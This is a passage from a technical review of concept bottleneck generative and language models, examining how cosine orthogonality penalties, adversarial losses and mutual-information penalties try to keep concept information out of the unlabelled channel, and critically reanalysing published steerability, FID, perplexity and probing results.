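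The model could also lower the penalty by weakening the copy. Suppose $u=(as,1)$, where $a$ sets the strength of the copy and the 1 stands for unrelated content. The cosine is $a/\sqrt{a^2+1}$, which shrinks with $a$. At $a=0.1$ it is about 0.1, but the sign of the first entry still reveals the concept. In a noisy channel, a copy this faint would be harder to use, so weakening it does some good. But the penalty does not favour weakening over rotation, and rotation does not make the generator any worse.

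Because the cosine ignores length, the free channel can also encode a concept in the length of its vector. Let $u$ be $(0,1)$ when the concept is absent and $(0,3)$ when it is present. It always points in the same direction, perpendicular to the known embedding, but its length shows whether the concept is present.

The penalty can also be high when the two channels share no information. If the known embedding is $(1,s)$ and $u$ is always $(1,0)$, then $u$ is constant and carries no information, but the cosine is still 0.71. A low cosine is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for independence. A covariance penalty, such as the one Madsen and colleagues use in Steerling-8B, would be zero in this case and would detect the two perpendicular copies above, because it measures how every entry of one channel varies with every entry of the other across many samples.

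More concepts don't necessarily make a perpendicular copy harder to find. In a space with $m$ dimensions, there is always a direction perpendicular to $k$ vectors if $k$ is smaller than $m$. Otherwise, the known embeddings may span the whole space and leave no such direction for $u$. The model can avoid this by keeping the known embeddings within part of the space and using the rest for $u$, but this reduces its capacity somewhat.

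The penalty prevents $u$ from pointing the same way as a concept's embedding. This is more useful in image classifiers, for which Ranasinghe and colleagues designed the original loss in 2021 to push the features of different classes towards right angles. Those features all share the same coordinates and go through the same final layer, so a right angle helps to separate them. It would also help here if the generator added $w_i$ and $u$ together, because a weighted sum along the direction of $w_i$ would then be unaffected by $u$. But the bottleneck concatenates them, and the next layer has separate weights for each, so rotating $u$ only changes which weights the decoder needs.

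### How well the models steer

This matters in practice only if it affects what happens when someone changes a concept. To measure the effect of such changes, Ismail and colleagues first trained classifiers on real images until each recognised its concept with at least 98 percent accuracy. They then generated images from random noise vectors and kept 1,000 vectors whose images lacked the concept, according to the classifier. They switched the concept on and generated new images from the same vectors. Their steerability score is the percentage of these new images that the classifier judged to have the concept.

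Every request in this test therefore requires a real change. However, the test only switches concepts on, never off, and it doesn't check that the rest of the picture stays the same, so a model that replaced an unsmiling man with a smiling woman would pass.

On celebrity faces with eight fairly balanced concepts, the GAN with a bottleneck scored 25.6 percent, while two conditional GANs, which receive the labels as an extra input, scored 8.7 and 9.2. With all 40 CelebA concepts, the gap widened, with scores of 23.1 against 2.9 and 1.2. On eight concepts, the diffusion model with a bottleneck scored 13.8 against 7.2 for the better baseline, and the autoencoder scored 16.3 against 5.9. The lead was smaller for GANs trained on bird pictures, at 21.3 against 18.5.

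These are large improvements over weak baselines. In absolute terms, the best model still failed on about three requests out of four.

The scores for single concepts vary widely. Setting "male" worked 53.7 percent of the time, "wavy hair" 30.5 and "smiling" 25.8. "High cheekbones" worked 9.8 percent of the time and "mouth open" 8.2, both below the stronger conditional GAN (11.8 and 13.5). With three concepts set at once, the bottleneck model still led that GAN by 31.0 to 25.0, but with five it trailed by 36.0 to 55.0.

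Leakage into $u$ is one possible reason for the low scores, but probably not the only one. Smiling, high cheekbones and an open mouth tend to occur together. If a user switches on "mouth open" alone, the embeddings for "smiling" and "high cheekbones" still describe a face with its mouth shut. The request then conflicts with the rest of the known channel, and removing the leakage from $u$ would not resolve that conflict. Ismail and colleagues deliberately separate only the known group from the unknown embedding, not the concepts from one another.

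Others have applied orthogonality among the concepts themselves. For classifiers, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, add a loss that pulls together the features of images with the same concept label and pushes those with different labels towards right angles. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) applies a similar penalty to the directions that represent concepts inside a trained network. According to the paper, if the penalty's weight is too large, the optimisation will most likely find random perpendicular directions that no longer match their concepts. The penalty on $u$ seems to carry the same risk, since it also acts on the known embeddings and could move them instead.

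### What the ablation shows about the penalty

Ismail and colleagues also retrained the GAN with one component missing at a time, using the eight face concepts:

| Version | Steerability (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete model | 25.6 |
| No orthogonality loss | 19.9 |
| No unknown embedding | 16.5 |
| No concept loss | 11.0 |

Without the concept loss, nothing in this model uses the labels, so the entry called "smiling" has no particular connection with smiles. Switching it on still produced the requested concept 11 percent of the time, presumably because any large change to the bottleneck alters the face, and some of the altered faces happen to cross the classifier's threshold. If so, 11 percent is a better estimate of the floor for this model than zero. Both conditional GANs scored below 11 percent, although a different architecture may have a different floor.

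The complete model scores 14.6 points above that floor, and removing the orthogonality loss lowers its score by 5.7 points. The penalty seems to help, since the complete model's score varied by only about half a point over three repetitions and a 5.7-point drop is unlikely to be chance. However, the paper doesn't report this variation for the ablated versions.

It is less clear that the penalty works by removing concept information from the unknown embedding $u$. The version without $u$ has no free channel for concept information to leak into, yet it steers worse than the version with an unpenalised free channel. Steerability therefore depends on more than leakage. Without $u$, the concept embeddings also have to encode pose, lighting and background, so changing one of them changes much else in the image. Image quality also drops so much that a classifier trained on real photographs may no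 longer recognise the concept.

The penalty could improve steering in three ways even if the information stays in $u$. First, as training rotates the copy, the weights that the decoder needs in order to use it keep changing, while the concept loss ties the known embedding to the labels. The decoder may come to rely more on the known embedding because it is steadier. Second, a perpendicular direction may already be in use for something like the background, so dropping the copy could be easier than moving it. Third, the penalty may change $w_i^+$ and $w_i^-$ in a way that makes switching between them more effective. I would guess the first, but the published numbers can't be used to test it.

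A probe could tell these explanations apart. If logistic regression recovered "smiling" from $u$ equally well with and without the penalty, the gain of 5.7 points would have to come from how the decoder uses the channels. The paper reports no probe of the unknown embedding, in the main text or the appendix. Ismail and colleagues open with the familiar objection that a probe cannot show whether a model uses the information it encodes, and they test interventions instead. That objection is a fair reason to do more than probe, but without a probe the amount of leakage is unmeasured. They name concept leakage as a limitation of their method.

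In another experiment, they generated 50 faces with the autoencoder, set "male" and "smiling" by hand, and judged by eye that the output matched the setting in 87 percent of cases. The classifier-based scores for the same type of model were much lower, at 14.3 percent for "male" and 19.4 percent for "smiling". Part of the gap arises because the 50 faces were a random sample, and many would already have had the requested value. But if half of them did, and the rest changed as often as in the classifier test, the match would still be under 60 percent. The remaining difference may come from more lenient judgement by eye, or from settings that switched a concept off.

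### The cost in image quality

Adding the bottleneck hardly changed the FID on celebrity faces. StyleGAN2's score rose from 9.0 to 9.1 and the diffusion model's from 9.1 to 9.3, while the autoencoder's improved from 8.4 to 8.2. On birds, StyleGAN2's score rose from 16.4 to 16.7. Ismail and colleagues computed each score from 40,000 generated images.

These figures measure how the whole bottleneck, including its extra embeddings, affects image quality, so they don't isolate the effect of the penalty. That would require the FID of the same model with and without the orthogonality loss, but the paper reports only steerability for that pair. The scores also describe images before any intervention. Images could look much worse after an edit that forces the decoder to combine a smile in one channel with a straight face in the other.

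The FID of 44.1 without an unknown embedding can't be compared directly with the 9.1, because the first comes from the simpler GAN used in the ablation and the second from StyleGAN2. The paper describes the change as a large degradation, which is easy to believe, but it doesn't give the simpler GAN's FID with the embedding intact.

In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) object that the method requires training a generator from scratch on labelled real images. They instead add a bottleneck to an already trained generator.

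### Protein language models with 718 concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) applied the same penalty to models of protein sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which these models treat as tokens, much as a text model treats words. During training, a quarter of the amino acids in each sequence are masked, and the model predicts them. The researchers trained versions with 24 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters.

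Of the 718 concepts, 704 are database annotations, such as the organism a protein comes from, its function or its location in the cell. The other 14 are physical and chemical properties that software can calculate from the sequence. Aromaticity, for instance, is the proportion of three particular amino acids.

The known channel is simpler than in the image models. A network predicts one value $\hat c_i$ per concept for the entire protein and multiplies it by a learned vector $e_i$ with two entries. The result, $z_i=\hat c_i e_i$, can carry only the concept's value. A separate network produces an unknown embedding $u_t$ for each sequence position $t$. The model joins $u_t$ to the full list of concept vectors $z=[z_1,\dots,z_k]$, and a single linear layer predicts the amino acid.

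The penalty also differs from the one in the image models, which compares $u$ with each concept separately. Here there is one cosine per position, between $u_t$ and the whole of $z$, so overlaps with different concepts can cancel. Suppose two concepts have values $a$ and $b$ and, for simplicity, $z=(a,b)$. If $u_t=(b,-a)$, the cosine is zero because $ab-ba=0$, yet $u_t$ contains both values in full. The free channel also has ample space. The cosine requires $u_t$ to be as long as $z$, which has 1,436 entries, two for each of 718 concepts. That is over three times the width of the smallest model's internal vectors.

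### Missing labels

Most proteins lack values for most concepts. Ismail and colleagues fill the gaps with default values and mask the errors on them, so missing labels don't contribute to the concept loss. Without the mask, the model would learn to predict the default whenever an annotation was absent.

They also train the decoder on true concept values instead of predicted ones, which should reduce leakage caused by wrong predictions. But the penalty may fail when labels are missing. If the database doesn't record a protein's organism, the decoder presumably receives the default value, and any information about the organism that helps to predict the amino acids has to come through $u_t$. If the default is zero, $z_i$ is also zero and adds nothing to the product $z\cdot u_t$. The penalty would then do nothing to keep that concept out of $u_t$ in the proteins where a leak is most useful. Their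 paper doesn't test this, but training separate probes on proteins with and without the annotation would.

The 14 calculated properties raise the problem of legitimate correlation from the previous section. The visible three quarters of a sequence are enough to estimate its aromaticity well. An unknown embedding that describes this context well enough to fill in a masked position will almost inevitably contain some information about aromaticity.

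### Steering proteins

For each of the 14 properties, Ismail and colleagues tried to raise the value in the 10,000 held-out sequences where it was lowest and lower it in the 10,000 where it was highest. They masked 5 percent of each sequence, set the concept to its maximum or minimum, and had the model fill in the masked positions. They counted an intervention as a success if the property moved in the requested direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

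The bottleneck models came close to 100 percent, more than 15 points above two kinds of conditional model, and moved the property about three times as far. When the researchers changed water-repellence and electric charge in turn, both properties moved in the right direction in 94 percent of the sequences, compared with 60 percent for the next best model and about 25 percent by chance.

Those percentages aren't comparable with the 25.6 percent for faces, because a protein counted as a success if it moved even slightly in the right direction, whereas a face had to acquire the concept. In a smaller test on 50 proteins, the average movement was 0.0435 on a scale where the training data run from 0 to 1. A large shift isn't possible because only 5 percent of the sequence can change.

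The choice of positions to mask also contributes. The bottleneck model masks the amino acids that its concept predictor identifies as holding the property back most. Masking random positions in the same model halved the average movement to 0.0218. One of the two conditional models had to use random positions because it doesn't predict concepts, so part of its deficit isn't due to the bottleneck. The other used the same selection method as the bottleneck model, which makes it a fairer comparison.

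Masking also makes the test easier to pass with a leaky free channel. When someone edits a photograph, $u$ describes the mouth that has to change. In a protein, masking hides the amino acids that the model will replace, so $u_t$ can only draw on the rest of the sequence. Good steering is therefore weaker evidence of a clean free channel for proteins than for faces.

The linear decoder's weights partly show which channel the model uses. Each concept has a weight for each amino acid, and many of these weights make chemical sense. For example, aromaticity has high weights for the three aromatic amino acids, and electric charge has negative weights for the acidic ones. The researchers also trained a model with a deliberate fault in how it scaled aromaticity. The weights for that concept were all close to zero, and interventions on it had no effect. Near-zero weights therefore identify a concept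 that nobody can steer. Large weights are weaker evidence that a concept can be steered, because $u_t$ may push the prediction the other way.

Since the decoder adds the contributions of the two channels, a strong enough intervention can outweigh a copy in $u_t$. Ismail and colleagues set a species concept to ten times its maximum and fed in proteins from other species. A separate classifier then assigned most of the outputs to the chosen species, rice in one test and human in another. The known channel can therefore dominate when a user sets it far beyond its normal range, but these tests provide little evidence about which channel dominates at ordinary settings.

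### Perplexity, and the missing ablation

The researchers measured perplexity on 10,000 antibody sequences. A perfect model would score 1, and one that guessed evenly among all 33 tokens would score 33.

| Model | 24M | 150M | 650M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBSTER, no concepts | 8.20 | 2.97 | – | – |
| ESM2, no concepts | – | 4.84 | 3.41 | 3.01 |
| Conditional | 4.57 | 2.62 | – | – |
| Conditional, with concept predictor | 4.07 | 2.74 | – | – |
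| Concept bottleneck | 4.29 | 3.20 | 2.48 | 2.50 |

The bottleneck models beat ESM2, a widely used protein model, at every size where both exist. They are far ahead of LBSTER at 24 million parameters but about 8 percent behind it at 150 million. The conditional models have an advantage because they receive true concept values as input. On these figures, the bottleneck does not consistently reduce performance, but the models without concepts are existing ones, so differences in training could hide a small reduction. Larger bottleneck models predicted sequences better, at least up to 650 million parameters, but were no easier to steer.

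Ismail and colleagues did not report a version without the orthogonality loss at any of the four sizes. The steering results therefore reflect the combined effect of the penalty, the training on true concept values, the restricted known channel and the linear decoder. Ismail and colleagues write that the loss "encourages, but does not guarantee, disentanglement", and acknowledge that concept information can remain in the unknown part. The only direct evidence for the penalty's effect in either project is the 5.7-point difference in one GAN trained on eight face concepts.

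## Adversarial losses: from face editing to a bottleneck language model

The cosine penalty doesn't use the concept labels, so the free channel can hold a complete copy of a concept without being penalized. Adversarial training adds a classifier that learns to predict the labels from the free channel, and the encoder's loss rises when the classifier succeeds. Rotating the copy by 90 degrees would help the encoder little, because the classifier could soon learn the new direction.

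### Fader Networks

In *Fader Networks*, Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017) built a face editor on this principle. Their encoder compresses a 256-by-256-pixel photograph into a free code $u$ of 2,048 numbers. The decoder receives $u$ and, at every layer, the photograph's true labels $c$, such as "glasses" or "smile". The known channel consists of the labels themselves, because the model doesn't predict the concepts. Lample and colleagues note that without further constraint, the decoder learns to ignore the labels.

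The adversary is a small network that takes $u$ and outputs a probability $q$ for each label. Over $m$ training photographs, its loss is the ordinary classification loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum \log q(c\mid u)$$

The encoder and decoder together minimise a different loss:

$$\mathcal L = \frac{1}{m}\sum \Big( \|\hat x - x\|^2 - \lambda_E \log q(1-c\mid u) \Big)$$

Here $1-c$ is the label vector with every value flipped, so the second term is lowest when the adversary confidently predicts the wrong value for every concept. Training alternates between updating the adversary and updating the encoder and decoder. Ideally the adversary would reach its optimum before each encoder update, but that would take too much computation.

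The weight $\lambda_E$ starts at zero and rises linearly to 0.0001 over the first 500,000 steps. Lample and colleagues call this schedule critical because, without it, the adversary's signal affected the encoder too strongly, even at low weights. But since the weight is near zero early in training, the model presumably first learns to copy the concepts into $u$, as an ordinary autoencoder does, and then has to unlearn it.

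If the final weight is too large, the code holds too little information about the photograph and the images come out blurry. If it is too small, changing a label has little effect.

To evaluate the edits, Lample and colleagues asked online workers whether each image looked like a real photograph and which value of the concept it showed. The figures are percentages of the workers' answers. IcGAN, an earlier editor, is a conditional GAN with an encoder added afterwards.

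| | Mouth open or closed | Smile | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks real: actual photographs | 92.6 | 87.0 | 88.6 |
| Looks real: Fader, no edit | 88.4 | 75.2 | 78.8 |
| Looks real: Fader, edited | 79.0 | 31.4 | 45.3 |
| Shows the requested value: Fader | 66.2 | 97.1 | 76.6 |
| Shows the requested value: IcGAN | 10.1 | 9.9 | 47.5 |

The workers chose between two values, so a score of 10 percent means that about nine in ten of IcGAN's edited faces still appeared to have the old value. Fader Networks did much better, but the edits that worked most reliably also looked least real. Workers recognised the edited smiles more often than the smiles in real photographs (97.1 percent against 88.3), but judged fewer than a third of those edited images to be real. The edits may have exaggerated the expression. With only three concepts, this is weak evidence of a trade-off between reliability and realism.

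The edited images support the claim that the decoder follows the labels. Lample and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the images confirm that the code does not vary with the concepts. But $u$ could still contain a copy of the concepts that the decoder doesn't use, and the paper doesn't report training a new classifier on the finished code to look for one. The selection procedure also favoured models whose edits worked, because it filtered candidates by reconstruction error and by a classifier's output on edited images, and people then chose the final model by eye.

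### Why the adversary's loss measures leakage

Fix the encoder and consider one value of $u$. Let $p(c\mid u)$ be the true probabilities of the concept values given that $u$. The adversary's average loss there is $-\sum_c p(c\mid u)\log_2 q(c\mid u)$, and its probabilities must add up to one. Minimising this with a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ for the constraint gives, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{p(c\mid u)}{q(c\mid u)} = \mu \quad \text{for every } c$$

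Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so $\mu = 1$ and $q = p$. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, prove this for their adversarial set-up. Putting the optimal $q$ back into the loss and averaging over $u$ gives

$$\min_q \mathcal L_{\text{adv}} = H(c\mid u) = H(c) - I(u;c)$$

The entropy $H(c)$ depends only on the labels, which the encoder cannot change. An encoder that maximises the loss of an optimal adversary therefore minimises $I(u;c)$, which is the leakage. This argument does not assume a linear relationship, so an optimal adversary would also detect the exclusive-or code that a covariance penalty misses.

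A real adversary is never quite optimal. Its loss, like a probe's, is $H(c\mid u)$ plus a penalty for the errors in its probabilities. The encoder can raise this loss equally well by removing information about the concept, which increases $H(c\mid u)$, or by recoding that information in a form the current adversary does not detect, which increases only the penalty. The difference $H(c)-\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ is a lower bound on the leak, and the encoder can lower this bound without reducing the leak.

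### Confident errors and uncertainty

The encoder's loss is commonly computed from the adversary's output in one of three ways. *Gradient reversal* uses the negative of the adversary's own loss. Fader Networks use the adversary's loss computed against the flipped label. The third option maximises the entropy of the adversary's prediction, making it as uncertain as possible. The table shows each loss in bits for a yes/no concept, at different probabilities that the adversary gives to the true label. The encoder is trained to lower these values.

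| Encoder loss | 1% on the true label | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal, $\log_2 q(c\mid u)$ | −6.64 | −1.00 | −0.01 |
| Flipped label, $-\log_2 q(1-c\mid u)$ | 0.01 | 1.00 | 6.64 |
| Negative entropy | −0.08 | −1.00 | −0.08 |

The first two losses are lowest when the adversary is confidently wrong. Suppose it gives every smiling face a 1 percent chance of smiling and every other face a 99 percent chance. Its accuracy is zero, but reversing its answers gives a perfect smile detector. So $u$ contains the whole concept, and the decoder can use it. The entropy loss penalizes this case as much as a confidently correct prediction.

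An optimal adversary would never be in that position, because it would already have reversed its answers. Against an optimal adversary, all three losses are lowest when $u$ carries no information about the concept. (For the flipped label, this holds because the loss is convex in $p(c=1\mid u)$, and the average of $p(c=1\mid u)$ must equal the base rate.) The choice among the losses therefore matters when the adversary lags behind the encoder, as it usually does in practice.

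A toy model with two numbers shows what can happen. Let the concept be $c=\pm1$, equally often, and let the free code be $u = s\,c$, where $s$ is the strength of the copy. The adversary has a single weight $w$ and gives the true label the probability $\sigma(ws)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If both sides take small gradient steps, gradient reversal gives

$$\dot w = s\,\sigma(-ws), \qquad \dot s = -w\,\sigma(-ws)$$

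Multiplying the first equation by $w$ and the second by $s$ and adding them gives zero, so $s^2+w^2$ stays constant and the pair moves in a circle. The adversary learns which sign of $u$ means "present", the encoder reverses the sign, the adversary relearns it, and the cycle repeats. If $s$ and $w$ are small, the adversary is right about half the time on average, as if by chance, even though $u$ always reveals the concept except when $s$ passes through zero. With the flipped label, the pair instead spirals toward zero, ever more slowly. With the entropy loss, $s$ shrinks to zero without changing sign.

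Roy and Boddeti found a similar contrast in a game with three weights, one each for the encoder, the adversary and a classifier for an unrelated task. With the task classifier's weight held at zero, the version that minimises the true label's likelihood circled, while the entropy version converged. Both versions converged when they gave the adversary a quadratic form.

They also compared the two losses by training a new classifier on the frozen encoder. On face photographs lit from five directions, the encoder had to preserve the person's identity and discard the direction of the light. The new classifier recovered the direction 57 percent of the time with the likelihood loss and 40 percent with the entropy loss. Identity accuracy was 89 percent with both. The entropy loss was better at hiding the direction, but 40 percent is still twice the chance rate.

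With more than two classes, a loss based on the likelihood of the true label also does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Roy and Boddeti compare the predictions (0.33, 0.17, 0.50) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for a sample of class 1. The loss is nearly the same for both, although only the first favours class 3 over class 2.

The entropy loss also doesn't need a label for each sample, so the encoder can train on unlabelled data. But it pushes the adversary's predictions towards equal probabilities, which is right only when the classes are equally common. If 30 percent of faces smile, an adversary given a code with no information about smiling should predict a smile with 30 percent probability, but the entropy loss pushes that prediction towards 50 percent.

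### A language model with an entropy term

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) combines the entropy loss with a concept bottleneck for text. The method starts from Llama 3, a pretrained language model with 8 billion parameters, and feeds its internal vector to two parallel layers. The concept layer has one neuron per concept and sets negative values to zero. The unsupervised layer is the free channel. A single linear layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary from the concatenated outputs of both layers.

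The concepts are the class labels of four datasets: positive or negative for film reviews (SST2) and for business reviews (Yelp), four news topics (AG News), and fourteen kinds of encyclopedia entry (DBpedia). Training minimises the sum of five losses:

$$\mathcal L_c + \mathcal L_t + \mathcal L_d + \mathcal L_e + \lambda R(W)$$

- $\mathcal L_c$ compares the concept neurons with the labels.
- $\mathcal L_t$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token.
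- $\mathcal L_d$ trains the adversary, a linear classifier, to predict the concept from the free channel.
- $\mathcal L_e$ trains the free channel to make that classifier uncertain.
- $R(W)$ penalises large weights $W$ between the concept neurons and the tokens, so that each concept affects few tokens.

If $p_j$ is the adversary's probability for class $j$, the entropy term is the average over training texts of

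$$\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

This is the negative of the entropy, so minimising it pushes the probabilities towards equality. The first four terms have equal weight, and the paper describes no gradual schedule like the one in Fader Networks. Sun and colleagues discard the adversary after training.

To test steering, they set the target concept's neuron to 100 and the other concept neurons to 0, then generated 100 tokens from an empty prompt. They used a separate classifier to check whether the text belonged to the target class, and measured the perplexity of generated text with the original Llama 3. The table compares models trained without and with the adversary. The last column gives the perplexity of a Llama 3 that they fine-tuned on the same data without a bottleneck.

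| Dataset | Concept accuracy (%), without → with | Steerability, without → with | Chance | Perplexity, without → with | Perplexity, no bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 96.76 → 96.38 | 0.57 → 0.82 | 0.50 | 59.19 → 116.22 | 84.70 |
| Yelp | 98.30 → 98.55 | 0.69 → 0.95 | 0.50 | 12.39 → 13.03 | 6.62 |
| AG News | 94.18 → 94.39 | 0.52 → 0.85 | 0.25 | 17.93 → 18.25 | 12.52 |
| DBpedia | 99.34 → 99.24 | 0.21 → 0.76 | 0.07 | 35.13 → 37.59 | 41.50 |

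Adding the adversary raises steerability by 25 to 55 points. Without it, the model scores close to chance on SST2, but twice the chance rate on AG News and three times the chance rate on DBpedia, so Sun and colleagues' description of these scores as close to random fits only SST2. Concept accuracy hardly changes, as expected, because it measures only the known channel.

### The price of the adversary

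On three of the four datasets, suppression raises perplexity only slightly, by 2 percent on AG News, 5 percent on Yelp and 7 percent on DBpedia. On Yelp and AG News, the bottleneck without the adversary accounts for at least nine tenths of the total increase over ordinary fine-tuning. The perplexity of Sun and colleagues' model on Yelp is about twice that of the fine-tuned Llama, though they describe the models' perplexities as similar.

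SST2 is the exception, since the adversary nearly doubles the perplexity there, from 59 to 116. That rise is too large to be covered by Sun and colleagues' argument that small differences are harmless because text that isn't fluent can reach about 500. It may not be reliable, though, because the paper gives a single value for each model. The figure for ordinary fine-tuning lies between the two, which suggests that scores on this dataset vary a lot for reasons unrelated to leakage.

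This kind of perplexity measures only how predictable the generated text is to another model, so dull or repetitive text can score well. The paper doesn't report the suppressed model's loss on held-out documents, which would show whether suppression makes it worse at predicting real text.

### What the steering gain shows

The gain of 25 to 55 points is much larger than the 5.7 points that the cosine penalty added for faces, although the two tests differ too much to compare directly. The gain is good evidence that the adversary makes the decoder use the concept neurons, but weaker evidence that the free channel no longer contains the concepts.

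The weight penalty $R(W)$ covers only the connections from the concept neurons. If the free channel has a copy of "sport", the final layer can produce sports words through either channel, but only the route through the concept neuron is penalised. If the model without the adversary kept this term, the penalty pushed it towards using the copy. Some of the improvement from adding the adversary may therefore come from cancelling a bias that the penalty introduced.

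The empty prompt makes the test easier, much as masking did for the proteins, because the free channel contains no topic at the start. Once the model has written a few words about sport, the free channel and the concept neuron both indicate the same topic. A harder test would start with half an article about business and then request sport.

Sun and colleagues come closer to this with a chatbot that has four concept neurons. Two detect whether a request is harmless or harmful, and the other two set whether the answer is harmless or toxic. A harmful request can conflict with the setting for a harmless answer. Interventions succeeded 91 percent of the time, but Sun and colleagues don't report results for the same chatbot without the adversary.

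Results with other base models are uneven. On AG News, models trained with the adversary reached a steerability of 0.90 with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 but only 0.62 with Mistral 7B, not far above the 0.52 that Llama 3 reached without an adversary. There is no ablation for either model, so it is unclear whether the adversary failed on Mistral or something else limited its steerability.

The paper doesn't report results from a newly trained classifier on the free channel, and its linear adversary could miss a non-linear code for the concept. That may matter less here than in an image generator, because the language model's final layer is also linear and can't easily use a code that a linear classifier can't detect. An adversary about as powerful as the part that reads the free channel could be enough to make steering work, even if a stronger probe still found the concept. This is a conjecture,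 and it wouldn't apply to a decoder with many non-linear layers.

### What newly trained classifiers find

The main objection to adversaries comes from text classification. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks on tweets to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They used an adversary with gradient reversal to try to remove information about the writer's race (using dialect as a proxy), gender or age. The labels were balanced, so guessing gave 50 percent accuracy.

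On the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy for race fell to around chance and stayed there, at 49.0 percent after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0 percent, and 59.7 percent on tweets not used in the adversarial training. The other tasks and attributes followed the same pattern, with new classifiers reaching 57.3 to 63.1 percent.

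Elazar and Goldberg found that the encoder leaked information about the writers even on the tweets it was trained on. New classifiers trained and tested within that data still reached 58.1 to 64.3 percent accuracy. Rare words were part of the problem, since the tweets whose writers the new classifiers consistently identified contained rarer words than the others. Those words may have received too few updates during training to lose their association with one group.

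These leaks are real but small. For two equally common classes, 56.0 percent accuracy implies a leak of at least 0.01 bits, and 59.7 percent at least 0.03. Leaks of that size would hardly affect an edit. The adversary's own score did not reveal them, which is the more serious finding.

Training pushes a generator harder to keep the concept, because it has to rebuild the text. Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018), three of whom also wrote the Fader Networks paper, tested this in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*. They used a text version of Fader Networks that rewrites a review with a different sentiment. They raised the adversary's weight in steps, then trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary on each finished encoder.

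| Adversary's weight | Adversary's accuracy in training (%) | New classifier's accuracy on test data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.45 | 93.8 |
| 0.01 | 75.47 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | 57.63 | 94.5 |
| 1 | 52.75 | 86.1 |
| 10 | 51.89 | 85.2 |

When the weight rises from 0 to 0.1, the adversary's accuracy drops by 32 points but the new classifier's doesn't drop, so all of the apparent progress is recoding. Even at a weight of 10, the code reveals the sentiment of 85 percent of the reviews, or roughly 0.4 bits per review if the two sentiments are equally common. Subramanian and colleagues concluded that controlling the output doesn't require a clean code and dropped the adversary from their model.

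*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a reply to Elazar and Goldberg that Elazar co-wrote, found that the new classifier generalised poorly to fresh tweets, even from the same source, and so seemed to depend on coincidences in one sample. The abstract refers to the mention-prediction task, whereas the 59.7 percent accuracy on unseen tweets came from the sentiment task, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The reply weakens the case built on accuracies only a few points above chance, but it has much less force against the result for rewritten reviews, where the new classifier scored 85 percent on test data.

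### Stronger adversaries

To strengthen the adversary, Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once with different starting values. The table gives the accuracy of the new classifier after each change. The rows marked "best" show the most successful of several settings, so they are somewhat optimistic.

| | Race (%) | Gender (%) | Age (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
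| No adversary | 64.5 | 60.1 | 59.4 |
| One adversary | 56.0 | 58.5 | 57.3 |
| Best larger adversary | 56.2 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
| Best heavier weight | 57.3 | 54.9 | 53.2 |
| Five adversaries | 54.8 | 54.1 | 55.7 |

Most of the changes lowered the new classifier's accuracy by 1 to 4 points, but none lowered it to 50 percent, and the best method varied by attribute. Only the group of five reduced the leak for all three attributes. Periodically restarting the adversary from scratch, which should stop the encoder from exploiting one adversary's weaknesses, did no better than these methods, and neither did combining them. When the attribute was correlated with the sentiment in the training data, larger adversaries made the leak worse, and the group of five reduced the new classifier's accuracy only from 60.6 to 58.6 percent.

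Several adversaries may all learn to detect the same feature. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) adds a loss term that encourages the adversaries' internal features to be orthogonal, so that each learns to detect something different. It reports less bias and more stable training than with standard adversaries.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) applied groups of adversaries to chest X-ray classifiers at three settings, in an exploratory experiment with one training run per setting. The score for recovering patients' demographic information, where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.961 to between 0.521 and 0.771. The score on the medical task fell from 0.840 to between 0.812 and 0.828. Only the strongest setting passed the paper's criterion on the test data, and it had failed on the development data. Non-linear probes recovered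 information that linear probes missed, which is a reason to test a model like that of Sun and colleagues with both.

### Unstable training

Strengthening the adversary can also make training unstable. In Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment experiment, multiplying the adversary's weight by five kept accuracy on the main task at 50 percent, which is chance. With five adversaries, accuracy stayed at chance for five passes through the data before improving, and with ten it never improved.

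Other papers report similar trouble with adversarial training. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) describes the method as "hard to get right and often touchy", and says that wrong settings quickly lead to divergence. *BLIND* (2022), which removes bias from text classifiers without demographic labels, reports that an early attempt at adversarial training was "highly unstable and impractical". The slow ramp in Fader Networks served to prevent this kind of failure.

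Instability also makes the leakage harder to monitor. An adversary's accuracy can stay near chance because the free channel holds no more information about the concept, because the encoder changes its code faster than the adversary can learn it, or because the adversary is too small to detect the information that remains. The training curve looks the same in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires training a new classifier after the encoder has stopped changing.

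## Mutual-information penalties in autoencoders and concept-residual models

An encoder can get past an adversary by hiding a concept instead of removing it, because the adversary's score gives only a lower bound on the mutual information $I(u;c)$. Mutual-information penalties target $I(u;c)$ itself or an upper bound on it.

The mutual information $I(u;c)$ is the natural target because it is zero exactly when $u$ and $c$ are independent, and because no reversible recoding of $u$ changes it. If $u$ contains a copy of the smile concept, rotating or shrinking that copy can defeat a cosine penalty but doesn't reduce $I(u;c)$. But nobody can compute $I(u;c)$ exactly, and the distribution of $u$ changes every time the encoder updates.

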